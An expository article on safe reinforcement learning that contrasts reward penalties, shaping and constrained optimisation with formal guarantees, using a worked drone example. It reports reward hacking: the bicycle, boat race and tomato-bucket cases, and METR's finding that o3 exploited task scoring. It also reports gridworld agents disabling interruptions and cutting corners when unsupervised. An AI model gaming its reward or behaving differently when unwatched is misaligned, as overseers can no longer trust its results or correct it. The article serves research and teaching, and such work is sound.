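# Conventional AI Safety Practice and Formal, Specification-Based Guarantees for Learning Agents

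## Learning agents and kinds of safety guarantee

A learning agent is a computer program that observes a situation, chooses an action and uses the outcome to choose better next time. Such programs play board games, steer robots and trade on financial markets. They make mistakes while they learn, and some continue to make them afterwards. Machine learning researchers have mostly dealt with this by adjusting the rewards the agent learns from, limiting what it may do, and testing it. Formal methods researchers instead write the required behaviour as a mathematical statement and prove that the system satisfies it. Both groups describe their results as safety, but their claims differ considerably in assumptions and scope.

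### Learning by trial and error

The standard way to build such an agent is reinforcement learning. The agent tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many rounds comes to favour the actions that bring more reward, without being told which action is right. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), a conference tutorial, illustrates this with a miniature Pac-Man game. The agent sees where Pac-Man, the ghost and the food are, and it can move in four directions or carry on as before. It gains 100 points for reaching the food and loses 1 point on every other step. It learns a *policy*, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The policy could be a lookup table in a game this small, but in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network.

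An agent that always takes the best action it knows of will never find a better one, so it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an exploring agent may do harm while finding out what is harmful, and that even an agent that has stopped exploring and acts on its best current knowledge may still pick an unsafe action. Any safety claim therefore needs to specify the period it covers. *Training* is the period in which the policy still changes. *Deployment* is the period in which the agent does its job, usually with the policy frozen. An agent that keeps learning while doing its job is in both periods at once.

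The mathematics behind all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), a distribution over starting states and a fixed number of steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy π gives, for each state, a probability for each action, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total

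V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In reinforcement learning the agent normally starts without knowing the probabilities P and learns from samples of them. A proof about the agent's behaviour needs P itself, or some stand-in for it, and that stand-in is the *environment model*. Much of the difficulty in joining proof to learning comes down to this one mismatch.

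The Pac-Man reward has no term for the ghost, so "avoid the ghost" is a separate requirement. A requirement written precisely, usually in a logic that can express what happens over time, is called a *specification*. *Formal verification* means proving that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. Goodall and colleagues combine the reward and the specification in one problem, which is to find the best policy among those that satisfy the specification at deployment and possibly during exploration.

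### A drone and two routes

An invented example, simple enough to work out by hand, makes the different kinds of claim easier to compare. It resembles Könighofer and colleagues' package-carrying drone, which the wind has a 5 per cent chance of pushing off its path, but the example's numbers do not describe any real aircraft.

A drone has to deliver a package. The short route takes 4 moves. Moves 2 and 3 pass a building, and on each of them the wind causes a collision with probability 0.05. Every move out of the cell between them carries the same risk, so the drone can avoid all risk only by staying out of that cell. The long route takes 8 moves and cannot end in a collision. The drone gains 10 points for delivery and loses 1 for each move, so a completed flight is worth 6 by the short route and 2 by the long one. A collision subtracts C points, with C left open for now, and ends the flight.

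How risky is the short route? The drone gets past move 2 with probability 0.95 and, if the gusts are independent, past move 3 with probability 0.95 again. It survives both with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The collision risk is therefore

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975,

a little under one flight in ten. It falls short of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 because a drone that crashes on move 2 never makes move 3.

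### What a safety claim can amount to

A common way to rank safety claims is by strength. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) uses three levels: the method only encourages the system to respect a constraint, the system respects it with some probability p, or the system always respects it. This ranking doesn't distinguish claims by source, such as a probability estimated from test flights and one computed from a model of the wind. Sorting by both source and strength gives five kinds of claim.

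**Observed behaviour.** Someone flies the drone 20 times and it does not crash. Recording this requires no assumptions, but using it to predict a safe twenty-first flight requires assuming that future flights will resemble the tested ones, and even then the evidence may be weak. On the short route, 20 flights in a row without a collision have probability 0.9025²⁰, or about 13 per cent, so a clean record is compatible with a crash rate of nearly one in ten. Benchmark scores are also observed behaviour. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies on agents built from large language models, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) distinguish such scores from proofs and note that most studies evaluate agents on static or sandboxed tasks, whereas real deployments are open-ended. People can observe an agent in training or in deployment, but the record covers only the runs they watched. Strictly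 speaking, observed behaviour is not a guarantee if a guarantee is a claim that follows from stated assumptions.

**A statistical bound from samples.** The same 20 flights support a guarantee if they are independent draws from the conditions the drone will meet later and the policy stays the same. If the true collision risk were above 14 per cent, 20 clean flights would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so we can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is at most 14 per cent. The method is attractive because it requires no knowledge of wind or buildings. However, the bound falls slowly, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299 flights without a collision. It also does not apply to a policy that is still being trained, because the earlier flights tested an earlier version of the policy.

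**A bound on an average.** The designer attaches a cost to harmful events and requires the expected total cost to stay under a limit. Wachi and colleagues call this one of the most popular formulations in the field. A single run can still exceed the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares two policies in a toy problem where going left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right stops both. A policy that may do at most 5 units of damage in every run goes left five times and then right. A policy that may do 5 units on average goes left each time with probability 5/6. That probability gives an average of exactly 5 units, but it also means that about one run in six does no damage and about one in six does 10 units or more.

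Such a bound holds only if the learning algorithm has found a policy that respects the limit and has estimated the cost correctly. The bound usually applies only to the finished policy. *Assured RL* (2020) reports that methods of this family tend to break their constraints many times during training, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) warns that they do not necessarily keep the agent safe while it learns.

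An average can still bound a probability, since the chance of ever being in an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality given by Wachi and colleagues. If a collision only dented the drone and the flight continued, the short route would have 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 expected collisions and a 0.0975 chance of at least one. If a collision ends the flight, there can be at most one, so the expected number of collisions equals the probability of a collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* uses an identity of this type to rewrite a limit on the probability of harm as a limit on an expected cost.

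**A bound on probability, given an environment model.** The figure 0.0975 is an example. An engineer can calculate it from two numbers and an assumption of independence before the drone first takes off, and can calculate the corresponding figure for any policy the agent might try in training. But if the wind actually causes a collision on one pass in ten, the risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, about double, and the earlier calculation is useless even though its arithmetic is correct.

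Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the requirement to know such probabilities is "seldom met in practice". They study shields, components that block unsafe actions as the agent runs, and replace each exact probability with a set of possible ones. The policy then has to be safe for every probability in the set. They obtain the sets using sampling methods with a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee, which means that with high probability the estimate is off by no more than a stated margin. The resulting safety guarantee is a hybrid, a model-based claim that depends on a statistical one.

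**Certainty, given an environment model.** A guarantee can also ignore probabilities and consider only what is possible. Könighofer and colleagues treat the environment as an opponent in a two-player game, and count an action as safe only if the agent can avoid unsafe states forever afterwards, whatever the opponent does. This rule excludes the short route because a gust could push the drone into the building, however rarely that happens. The long route remains, and the drone never collides on it as long as the model includes every hazard there. The guarantee would not cover a crane that went up along the route last week if nobody added it to the model.

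Requiring certainty can also make a guarantee less useful. Könighofer and colleagues observe that a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with other aircraft that behave very erratically, in which case no action qualifies as safe and the designer has to accept a small risk instead. But where certainty is attainable, it can cover training as well as deployment, because a component that checks each action before the drone carries it out works the same whether the policy is finished or still random. The same is true of a component that enforces a limit on risk computed from a model.

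*RECREG* (2026) has three modes, whose guarantees depend on how much the designer knows about the environment. Given the exact transition probabilities, it guarantees safety from the beginning of training. If it has to estimate them from data, the guarantee becomes statistical. Without any model, it guarantees only that learning eventually converges, so a drone, for example, could still injure someone early in training.

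### Where the two traditions came from

In 1969 Tony Hoare published a set of rules for proving, line by line, that a program that starts in a given condition must finish in another. In the 1970s Susan Owicki and David Gries extended the approach to programs that run at the same time and share data. These proofs took a great deal of human labour. In the early 1980s Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, developed model checking, in which a computer searches all the reachable states of a model for a violation of the specification. The three shared the 2007 Turing Award for this work.

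Reinforcement learning has different origins, in the study of how animals learn from reward and punishment and in the engineering theory of optimal control. Its practitioners have mostly judged an agent by the score it gets when run. That worked well for games, where losing harms nobody. Könighofer and colleagues date the surge of interest in deep reinforcement learning to around 2013 and DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, brought the field wide public attention.

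*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) explains why proofs about ordinary software do not simply carry over to robots. Programmers can define the correctness of ordinary software against a fixed, known model of the machine. The paper's example of success is seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. A robot, however, operates in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. The difference may be one of degree, since a proof about a kernel also assumes that the processor works as documented, but a robot's surroundings come with no such documentation.

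Russell and colleagues write the resulting theorem as a conditional: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. An agent with a valid proof can therefore still fail if φ is false, as with the crane, or if ψ is badly chosen. Their example of a badly chosen ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its own container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Similarly, a drone that never takes off satisfies "never hit a building" perfectly. They argue that no proof can rule out a badly chosen ψ, because "desirable" has no formal definition against which to check it.

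They saw two ways around the missing model, both limited. One is to prove only that the agent acts correctly *given what it knows*, without proving anything about the real world. The other is to let the agent learn about its surroundings and bound the error statistically, but the PAC bounds of the time mostly covered unrealistically simple settings and even there needed prohibitively large samples. There is also the ordinary problem of showing that the code implements the intended learning algorithm. More than ten years on, the diagnosis has held up rather well, since both *RECREG* and the work of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues start from the lack of a model.

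Despite the two groups' complementary weaknesses, Dantas and colleagues say that formal methods, machine-learning safety and security engineering seldom engage with one another. They base this judgement on reading 38 studies of language-model agents, not on a count of citations, and it may not hold for reinforcement learning in general, where the evidence is mixed. Wachi and colleagues give specifications in logic a few sentences and leave them outside their theoretical framework. Könighofer and colleagues, who come from the formal side, treat reward design, cost limits and shields as three branches of one field. Shields come from the study of reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to their inputs. The first work on using them with reinforcement learning appeared in 2018, about five years after deep reinforcement learning became popular.

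## Making the reward discourage harm

The simplest way to teach a learning agent to avoid something is to add a penalty for it to the reward, such as the C points the drone loses for a collision. The learning algorithm stays the same.

### The price of a collision

Suppose that the drone has to fly one of its two routes and that later rewards count in full (γ = 1). On the short route it delivers the package with probability 0.9025 and earns 6. With probability 0.05 it hits the building on move 2, after paying for two moves, and the flight is worth −2 − C. With probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 it gets past move 2 and hits the building on move 3, which is worth −3 − C. The expected return is therefore

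0.9025 × 6 − 0.05 × (2 + C) − 0.0475 × (3 + C) = 5.1725 − 0.0975·C.

The long route always returns 2. The short route is better when 5.1725 − 0.0975·C is more than 2, or when C is below about 32.5. A drone that maximises expected reward therefore takes the risky short route at C = 30 and the long route at C = 35.

If a closed street lengthens the long route from 8 moves to 12, that route's return falls to −2 and the threshold rises to 7.1725 / 0.0975, or about 73.6. Before the closure, a penalty of C = 50 kept the drone away from the building. After retraining with the same penalty, the drone flies past the building and crashes on nearly one flight in ten. An agent trained with a penalty will still risk harm whenever the reward it gains by doing so exceeds the expected penalty.

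The drone can learn all this by trial and error without knowing anything about the wind, but the designer needs to know that the risk on each pass is 5 per cent to work out whether C = 50 is enough. If the risk were 2 per cent, the threshold for the original routes would be about 92.5, and C = 50 would be too low.

Making C enormous would work in this example because the long route carries no risk, but real routes always carry some. If the long route had a collision risk of one in a thousand and the drone could decline a flight for a return of 0, it would stop taking off once C passed about 2,000. A large penalty also doesn't prevent the first collision, because the drone learns about the penalty by colliding.

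Professional designers also get these penalties wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues wrote eight sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published work on self-driving cars, and found "near-universal flaws". One check, which resembles the drone calculation in reverse, works out the highest crash risk the reward function would allow in exchange for completing the trip.

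### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers also change rewards to speed up learning. The drone earns its 10 points only at the end, and an agent that moves at random may need many flights to get there once. *Reward shaping* adds smaller rewards along the way, but these can lead the agent to learn a different task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) therefore asked which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

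Their answer uses a *potential*, a number Φ(s) that the designer attaches to each state s, for instance a higher number nearer the destination. For a move from s to s′ the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

F(s, a, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is harmless, add up the extra rewards over three moves, discounting each as usual:

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γ·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

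Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum over T moves telescopes to γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. The return of every policy from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. For tasks that never end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the condition that the potential must be bounded, so that γᵀ·Φ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows.

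Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, go through a second proof line by line. Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q, and regrouping, gives the equation that defines Q for the shaped task. So shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the action that was best there stays best.

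Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition without this form may change the best policy, unless it only rescales the reward or the designer knows something more about the environment.

This theorem offers no protection against collisions. Suppose the designer tries to keep the drone away from the building by giving the cell beside it a potential of −20 and every other state 0. With γ = 1, the drone loses 20 points when it enters the cell and gains them back when it leaves. If it hits the building on the way out, it still regains the 20 points because the flight ends in a state with potential zero, and if it hits the building on the way in, it never loses them. The short route still returns 5.1725 − 0.0975·C, and at C = 20 it is still the best policy, whatever potential the designer picks. Giving the collision itself a potential of −20 would make a difference, but only because it breaks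 the rule about final states and amounts to raising C by 20.

Potential-based shaping can speed up learning. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, it has the same effect as using the potential as the agent's initial estimate of how good each state is. Shaping therefore saves time when the potential is a good estimate, but it can slow learning when the estimate is poor.

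Potential-based shaping can also make training more dangerous. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a 9 × 9 grid through a single gap in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. In the first 500,000 steps, agents without shaping died in 22.5 per cent of episodes. The figure was 28.9 per cent with a potential based on the shortest safe path and 53.3 per cent with one based on straight-line distance to the goal.

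The rule about final states explains much of this. Both potentials are negative everywhere except at the end, where they are zero, so any ending brings a bonus. Halfway along, under the straight-line potential, a step into lava earns about 0.5 from shaping, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The difference cancels over a whole episode, as the theorem requires, but an agent that has barely begun training has not yet learned this. The experimenters also tried a lower potential next to the lava, equivalent to the drone's warning cell, and the death rate was 56.3 per cent. They treat the death rates as exploratory, and with ten runs per condition on small grids, the exact sizes mean little. The shortest-path potential did speed up learning on this task.

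### Bonuses that open loopholes

Shaping that doesn't telescope can fail in a more basic way. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case, in which an agent learned to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away from it. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the bonus on each lap.

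Klassen illustrates the problem with an example in which the agent loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 points for each move in the right direction, one step forward and one step back earn 3 − 2 = 1 point. By repeating this forever, the agent can earn more than any finite prize. A potential-based bonus would subtract 3 points for the step back, so each repetition would lose 2 points.

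Khabibullaev and Dandekar deliberately repeated the mistake by rewarding their agents for progress towards the goal without penalising them for retreating. The agents failed to learn the task in all 20 runs, and the trained agents went round in loops in nearly every test episode. On the lava grid, these agents also had the lowest death rate of all in early training, 7.7 per cent, presumably because they hardly went anywhere, so a safety measure based only on deaths would have ranked them safest.

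*Reward hacking* means collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend. The bicycle agent did exactly what its reward function rewarded, although the term suggests something devious.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, turned such problems into a small test suite. Its worlds have at most 10 × 10 cells, and each has two scores. The agent sees the reward and learns from it, but it never sees the performance function, which measures what the designers actually wanted. The paper calls a task a *specification problem* when the two scores differ, and a *robustness problem* when they agree but something else makes the task hard.

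They trained two algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each world.

| Problem | The situation | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | A cell on the way to the goal stops the agent half the time; a button switches this off | A2C pressed the button; Rainbow ignored the interruptions |
| Side effects | The quickest path pushes a box where nobody can move it back | Both pushed the box |
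| Absent supervisor | A short cut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | Both took the short cut when the supervisor was away |
| Reward gaming: boat race | Entering an arrow tile clockwise pays 3 points | Both went back and forth instead of completing laps |
| Reward gaming: tomatoes | A bucket over the head makes every tomato look watered | Both used the bucket |
| Self-modification | Whisky pays 5 points and then makes most moves random | Rainbow drank it; a variant with a different learning rule avoided it; A2C did not take part |
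| Changed surroundings | The bridge over a lava lake moves by one cell after training | Both behaved erratically and scored far below zero |
| Friend or foe | Someone helpful, hostile or indifferent hides a reward in one of two boxes | A2C did nearly as well as possible; Rainbow ended up doing poorly against the foe |
| Safe exploration | The agent must cross an island without touching the water | Both reached the goal, after stepping into the water more than 100 times |

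Both algorithms are now long out of date, and Leike and colleagues expected them to fail the specification problems because neither could find out what the designers wanted. The results still help separate two kinds of failure. An agent that falls into lava loses reward, so more training or a better algorithm tends to help. An agent with a bucket on its head already gets the maximum reward, so it has no incentive to stop, and better optimisation makes this kind of failure more reliable.

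The boat race comes from a video game in which a misspecified reward led an agent astray, as OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes. Leike and colleagues attribute the problem in the gridworld version to a reward that is not potential-based. That diagnosis is right, but a potential over positions would not fully fix the problem. A full lap returns the boat to its starting position, so the potentials would also cancel over the lap, and racing as intended would earn nothing from them. The designer would have to specify the task properly by rewarding completed laps separately.

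In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a simplified stand-in for the true reward *unhackable* if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They show that this condition is very demanding. If the agent may choose among all policies, including random ones, then any stand-in that ranks policies even slightly differently from the true reward is hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant and so gives all policies the same rank.

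The drone example shows how easily this happens. Suppose the true penalty for a collision is 1,000 points, but the designer sets it at 20. Switching from the long route to the short one then raises the score under the designer's reward from 2 to about 3.2, but lowers the true score from 2 to about −92. However, useful unhackable stand-ins for the true reward do exist when the agent can choose only among a finite set of policies.

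### Rewards learned from human judgements

Writing the reward down is error-prone, so people could instead judge the agent's behaviour and let a second program learn the reward from their judgements. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets this out as a research programme. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict a user's feedback on what the agent does, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. The agent and the reward model learn at the same time, so the user can correct the reward model when the agent tries something new. When applied to language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

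Often the feedback is a choice between two examples. Someone watches two drone flights, A and B, and says which was better. The reward model gives each flight a score, R(A) and R(B), and training adjusts the scores until

1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

matches the probability that people prefer A. A lead of 1 point means that they choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 3 points about 95 per cent. Nobody has to say how many points a hard landing should cost.

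Leike and colleagues say the programme assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption seems safe for parcel delivery but less so for a long computer program or a legal argument, which can look right but be wrong.

The first assumption runs into the reward hacking problem again, because the learned reward is also a stand-in. Suppose the reward model slightly misjudges each of ten thousand possible flights, scoring them too high as often as too low. An agent seeking the highest score will tend to find flights that the model overrates, and the more flights it searches, the more of the winning score is likely to be error. Leike and colleagues had already warned in the gridworlds paper that agents can exploit a slightly wrong learned reward where feedback is scarce. They added that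 tampering with observations, as in the tomato world, can remain a problem even after plenty of training.

The problem gets worse in new surroundings, because designers have particular training situations in mind and a reward that works there may lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by treating the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and having the agent act cautiously where that evidence is ambiguous. The method worked on toy problems. A drone using it would keep clear of playgrounds if none of its training flights had passed one, though some deliveries would be longer.

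An agent that keeps learning its reward while it acts poses another problem because its actions affect what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, show that such an agent may deliberately steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to collect. For example, a drone that learns from customer ratings could come to favour customers who rate everything highly. The shaping theorem does not help here because, as Bahrpeyma points out, RLHF replaces the task's reward instead of adding to it, so there is no original best policy for the theorem to preserve.

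Reward hacking also occurs in large language models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described it in o3, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). On a set of machine-learning research tasks, o3 exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring in about 30 per cent of runs. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in under 1 per cent. METR suggests that the gap arose because the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks. These tests were run on a finished model, so they give little direct evidence about what happened in training, and the rate varies too much with opportunity to be a fixed property of the model. Cheating on evaluations is also a problem for testing itself.

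### What rewards do well

Despite these faults, rewards have two advantages that are hard to replace. The first is that the agent needs no model of its environment, so the method works where nobody could write down the probabilities, including most places where people would like to use robots.

The second is that a reward can express preferences that nobody knows how to define. People can tell a considerate delivery from an inconsiderate one, but nobody has defined "considerate" precisely enough for a proof. Leike and colleagues argue that some intentions may have no precise formal version, in which case learning them from examples is the only option. Engineers can also generate rewards from logical formulas where they have them.

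Penalties in the reward suit many things that a drone can reasonably trade off against each other, such as delay, noise and battery wear. Collisions with people are different, because few designers would want the acceptable number to rise when a street closes and the detour gets longer. One way to prevent that is to remove collisions from the reward and set a separate limit on them.

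## Limiting what the agent may do with costs and rules

A separate limit on collisions turns the agent's task into a *constrained Markov decision process*, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the task as finding the policy π that

maximises V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where C(π) is the expected total cost, added up in the same way as the reward in V(π), and d is the limit that the designer chooses. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. If the model is finite and the designer knows its probabilities, a standard technique called linear programming finds the best policy directly. Learning methods are for the other cases.

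Suppose the drone's cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 0.05 expected collisions per flight. The short route exceeds the limit at 0.0975, and the long route stays below it. The best policy takes the short route as often as the limit allows, on a share q of flights, and the long route on the rest. The limit requires 0.0975·q ≤ 0.05, so q is at most about 0.51. Before any collision penalty, the short route returns 5.1725 on average and the long route 2, so the mixture returns about 3.63.

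### A penalty that tunes itself

An agent that doesn't know the wind cannot do this calculation. The usual remedy is the *Lagrangian method*, which charges the agent λ points per unit of cost and keeps adjusting λ, the *multiplier*. In each round the agent learns to maximise reward minus λ times cost, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty. The algorithm then measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

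λ ← max(0, λ + α·(C(π) − d)).

The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. The number α sets how fast.

Suppose α = 100, λ starts at 0, and the drone always finds the best route for the current λ. It flies the short route, exceeds the limit by 0.0475, and λ rises by 4.75. After seven such rounds λ reaches 33.25, which is above 32.5, the penalty at which the two routes are worth the same. The drone therefore switches to the long route, which is 0.05 under the limit, so λ falls by 5 to 28.25 and the drone returns to the short route. It then keeps switching as λ moves up and down around 32.5. Over many rounds the rises and falls must cancel, so the drone flies the short route in 0.05/0.0975, or 51 per cent, of rounds. A smaller α gives smaller swings but a slower start. At α = 10, the drone would fly the short route for the first 69 rounds.

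The method therefore adjusts the penalty automatically, and the penalty settles at the value a well-informed designer would have calculated. It does better than a fixed penalty when conditions change. If the street closure again lengthens the long route to 12 moves, λ rises to about 73.6, and the drone still takes the short route 51 per cent of the time. Its return drops to about 1.68, but its collision rate stays at 0.05. With a fixed penalty of 50, the retrained drone gave up the long route altogether.

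Training with a fixed penalty can be sensitive to the penalty's size, as Achiam and colleagues found when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. The robot incurred very high costs with a penalty coefficient of 1, but when the coefficient was 5 it stayed safe and never learned to earn any reward.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, because "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Somebody still has to write the cost, and may write it badly. Ray and colleagues point out that an agent can instead learn a cost function from people's judgements, just as it can learn a reward, but a learned cost is open to the same errors as a learned reward.

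### What an average leaves out

The drone's mixture meets the limit although half of its flights have a risk of 0.0975, nearly twice the limit. Someone who lives in the building might reasonably object that flights elsewhere don't make her any safer. If the designer wants *every* flight to have a risk of at most 0.05, the drone must always take the long route.

A limit on average cost also allows single runs to far exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, therefore measure the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of runs (the conditional value at risk) and count a policy as tail-safe only if that figure is also within the limit. The drone's mixture collides on 5 per cent of its flights, so half of the worst 10 per cent are collisions. The average cost of that worst 10 per cent is 0.5, ten times the limit. To pass, the drone could take the short route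 on at most about 5 per cent of flights, for a return of about 2.16.

Setting the limit on average cost to zero also constrains individual runs, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero in practically every run. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tests learning methods in this setting. In the Lagrangian method, however, the multiplier can never decrease when the limit is zero, because the cost is never below the limit. Each collision during training raises the multiplier permanently, and an agent with a very high multiplier may stop doing anything useful where no route is entirely safe.

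### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method is meant to produce a final policy that stays within the limit, but the drone broke the limit in each of its first seven rounds. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay within the limit, or close to it.

Their algorithm, CPO, keeps the average change in the policy's action probabilities at each update within a small distance δ. The policies within this distance form the *trust region*. Because these policies are close to the old one, data gathered with the old policy gives reasonable estimates of their reward and cost. CPO picks the policy in the trust region with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within d. It calculates the multiplier afresh at each update, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind changes in the policy.

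If CPO could solve this problem exactly, the new policy's cost would satisfy

C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)².

ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses every action after it. With illustrative values of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so once ε passes about 0.07, the bound allows more cost than could occur. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that always stays within the limit if the starting policy does, but they expected its policy changes to be too small for practical use.

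The guarantee weakens further when the policy is a neural network, because CPO must then use linear approximations of the reward and cost and estimate both from sampled runs. Errors in these approximations and estimates can put the policy over the limit. If no permitted step would bring it back under, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step to reduce the cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by training on a higher cost that included the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

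"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its algorithm, CPO, on simulated robots that ran in circles inside a safe zone or collected apples among bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often went over or well under. On the circle task, the four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method behaved acceptably until about update 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier that penalizes cost could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could substantially reduce the reward.

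### Safety Gym

In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds in which a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), described an ideal self-driving car, which would learn to avoid accidents without having any. Ray and colleagues tested CPO and two Lagrangian methods on 18 of these worlds, together with PPO and TRPO, two popular learning algorithms that ignore cost. The average results, with PPO set to 1, were as follows:

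| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit after training | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO, the method with a theoretical guarantee, exceeded the cost limit in virtually every world, while the simpler Lagrangian methods roughly kept to it. Ray and colleagues blame CPO's approximations and infer that these worlds are harder than the earlier ones. The two sets of results are not quite comparable, because Ray and colleagues left out the inflated cost that had given CPO a safety margin. Still, Achiam co-wrote both papers, so the test is unlikely to have been designed to make CPO look bad.

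The Lagrangian methods achieved safety by sacrificing most of the reward. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 0.0 on the same scale, so its low cost is little evidence of success.

Even a perfect score on this benchmark would permit a lot of harm. An episode has 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, and the limit is 25 per episode. A robot that stayed exactly at the limit for all 10 million training steps would take 250,000 unsafe steps. This hardly matters in a simulator. Ray and colleagues concede that standard methods without a model or a memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them, which means those methods cannot produce the accident-free car.

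### Newer methods and what they achieve

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) damped the multiplier's swings with PID control, a technique used in thermostats and cruise control. The ordinary update responds only to the accumulated excess, so it reacts late. PID control also responds to the present excess and to how fast the cost is changing, but it has three settings instead of one. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, the multiplier oscillates again if the response to present excess is set too high and becomes sluggish if it is set too low.

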